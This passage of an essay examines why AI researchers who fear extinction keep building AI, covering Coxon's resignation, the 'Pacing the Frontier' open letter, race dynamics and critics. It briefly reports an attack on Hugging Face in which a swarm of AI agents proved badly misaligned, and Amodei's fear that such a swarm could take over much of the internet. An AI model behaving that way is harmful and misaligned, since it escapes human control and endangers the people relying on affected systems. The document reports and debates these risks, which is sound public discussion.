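Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts that more than 100 million people saw overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Fortune's headline says he spent three years at Anthropic, but he had been there for four months and had worked at OpenAI before that. At both companies he did research on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. People who work on pretraining spend much of their time looking for small improvements in prediction. Their job is therefore probably the closest one at a frontier company to the leaf engineer's, but Coxon was still alarmed.

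He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but express fear in private. Several colleagues publicly agreed. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had worked at Google DeepMind, called this a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Hubinger agreed, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but found the pace of progress terrifying.

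Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent can both sincerely say "could." These replies also came from people who chose to answer a famous post, and both Hubinger and Turner worked on safety. The replies show that some people inside the companies are seriously afraid, and they make it hard to believe that such fear is rare, but they don't show what share of the staff feel it.

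Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he expected that companies under pressure to race would eventually cut corners on safety. He lost money by leaving two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter warns of "a real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and says the effort to build the tools should be international.

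An early copy of the signatures and comments on *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 people, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Leaders of several of the companies had signed openly, but some staff apparently still saw a downside to being named. The list also includes recruiters, sales staff and a content producer, so not everyone on it is a practitioner.

Seventy people left comments, and several said their everyday work had made them worried. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that every month the models do more of the work of designing and analysing experiments, and that he didn't know where this would stop. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote his own code a year earlier and now only gives instructions. A Google researcher with a decade in AI had been surprised by its progress every few months, however often she revised her predictions. Geoff Penington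 of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wished they were harder.

These researchers work on small improvements and have clearly considered what the improvements add up to, so incremental work doesn't prevent everyone from thinking about success. It may have that effect only on people who see their small gains in isolation. Staff at a frontier company see everyone's gains combined in a new model several times a year, while an engineer who works on a leaf classifier sees only a slightly better leaf classifier.

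The number of signatures is still only a rough guide to how worried people are, because some signatories were fairly calm. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Soares, who gave the talk at Harvard, complained that the wording was so soft that a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems when a signatory meant the end of humanity. That vagueness probably attracted more signatures, as Mowshowitz thinks it was meant to, but it also makes each one less informative.

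Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never opened the email. The share was probably much higher among senior researchers, whom the organisers seem to have approached first. By October, more than 1,300 people had signed.

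### Reasons for building what one fears

If worried people continue the work, something other than a failure to think about the risk must explain it. Signatories most often cited competition. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the technology arrives at almost the same time anyway. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody raced.

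That description fits companies that care mostly about market share. But if AI companies' leaders are as frightened as they say, their situation may be different, and each would happily slow down once it was sure the others had. In that case, they lack trust and a way to check. Some signatories seem to share this view. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone knows that everyone else wants to slow down.

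Governments give the same reason for not slowing down. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause".

People at Anthropic also hope to do the work more safely than others would. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety. This reduces the danger only if the company's example lowers the risk more than the added competition raises it. Nobody has measured either effect, but suppose the company's influence lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent, while the presence of one more strong competitor makes everyone hurry and raises it by six points. The risk would then be 21 percent, one point higher than without the company.

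Every company can also make this argument, and they can't all be the most responsible. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing to be first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. He told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

Others expect the benefits to be enormous. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he sees delay as causing deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean roughly 20 million more deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so a one-year delay would be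 worth it if it lowered the risk by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly. His hopes for medicine therefore support building AI eventually, but on his own estimates they do little to justify rushing.

Amodei now agrees about the pace, and writes that two developments in 2026 convinced him that companies must slow down: AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents could be badly misaligned. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Amodei proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

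Some builders also believe that advanced AI will arrive whatever they do. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes Amodei, who in January called the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable". After leaving Google, Hinton said he consoled himself with the normal excuse that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. His earlier answer to Bostrom, that discovery was too sweet, is less flattering, so it may be more honest. Salaries presumably matter too, although few people mention them.

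### Critics of the warnings

Some critics think warnings from the people who build AI are a form of advertising, since a product that could end the world sounds very powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt, and his denial is more credible because he no longer gains from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1 percent better chance of survival, though Zeteo points out that he hasn't had to do so.

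The suspicion is more plausible for executives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's remark that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when he proposed slowing it. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may no longer be the best sales pitch. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

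Bores's evidence is the most damaging, because lobbying against audits is hard to reconcile with wanting outside control. But it is about a company's conduct, and many of the company's researchers may disagree with its lobbyists. Karpf's main point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because it is about who should decide the pace.

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that it hardly matters what the executives believe, because talk of extinction lets them avoid addressing the harms AI already causes, just as public opposition to data centres is growing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether such talk distracts the public, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present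 harms. The experiments don't rule out that such talk distracts legislators, who have limited time and hear from many lobbyists.

### Ordinary engineers

These cases are unrepresentative because newspapers report when a famous scientist changes their mind, but not when an engineer reads the arguments, is unconvinced and goes back to work. Counting well-known converts would therefore exaggerate how often thinking about the risk leads to alarm, even if they all described their reasons accurately.

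Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, describes a strong undercurrent of dread at an October conference in Berkeley, where a friend at a major company said that the labs had plans for controlling AI for the next 14 months and nothing reasonable after that. The few hundred guests included safety activists and their funders, so the mood there is also a poor guide to the mood in an ordinary office.

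Famous researchers are also in a different position from most of their colleagues. Hinton was 75 and could afford to leave Google, while a 30-year-old with a mortgage has more reason to keep quiet, or to avoid reaching a conclusion that would make the job unbearable. The evidence that persuaded people at frontier companies, such as a model taking over their own programming, may also look different elsewhere. The leaf engineer probably uses the same coding assistant as Alex Cloud, but sees it as a tool for correcting labels faster, and the job doesn't require asking what the assistant's makers are trying to build.
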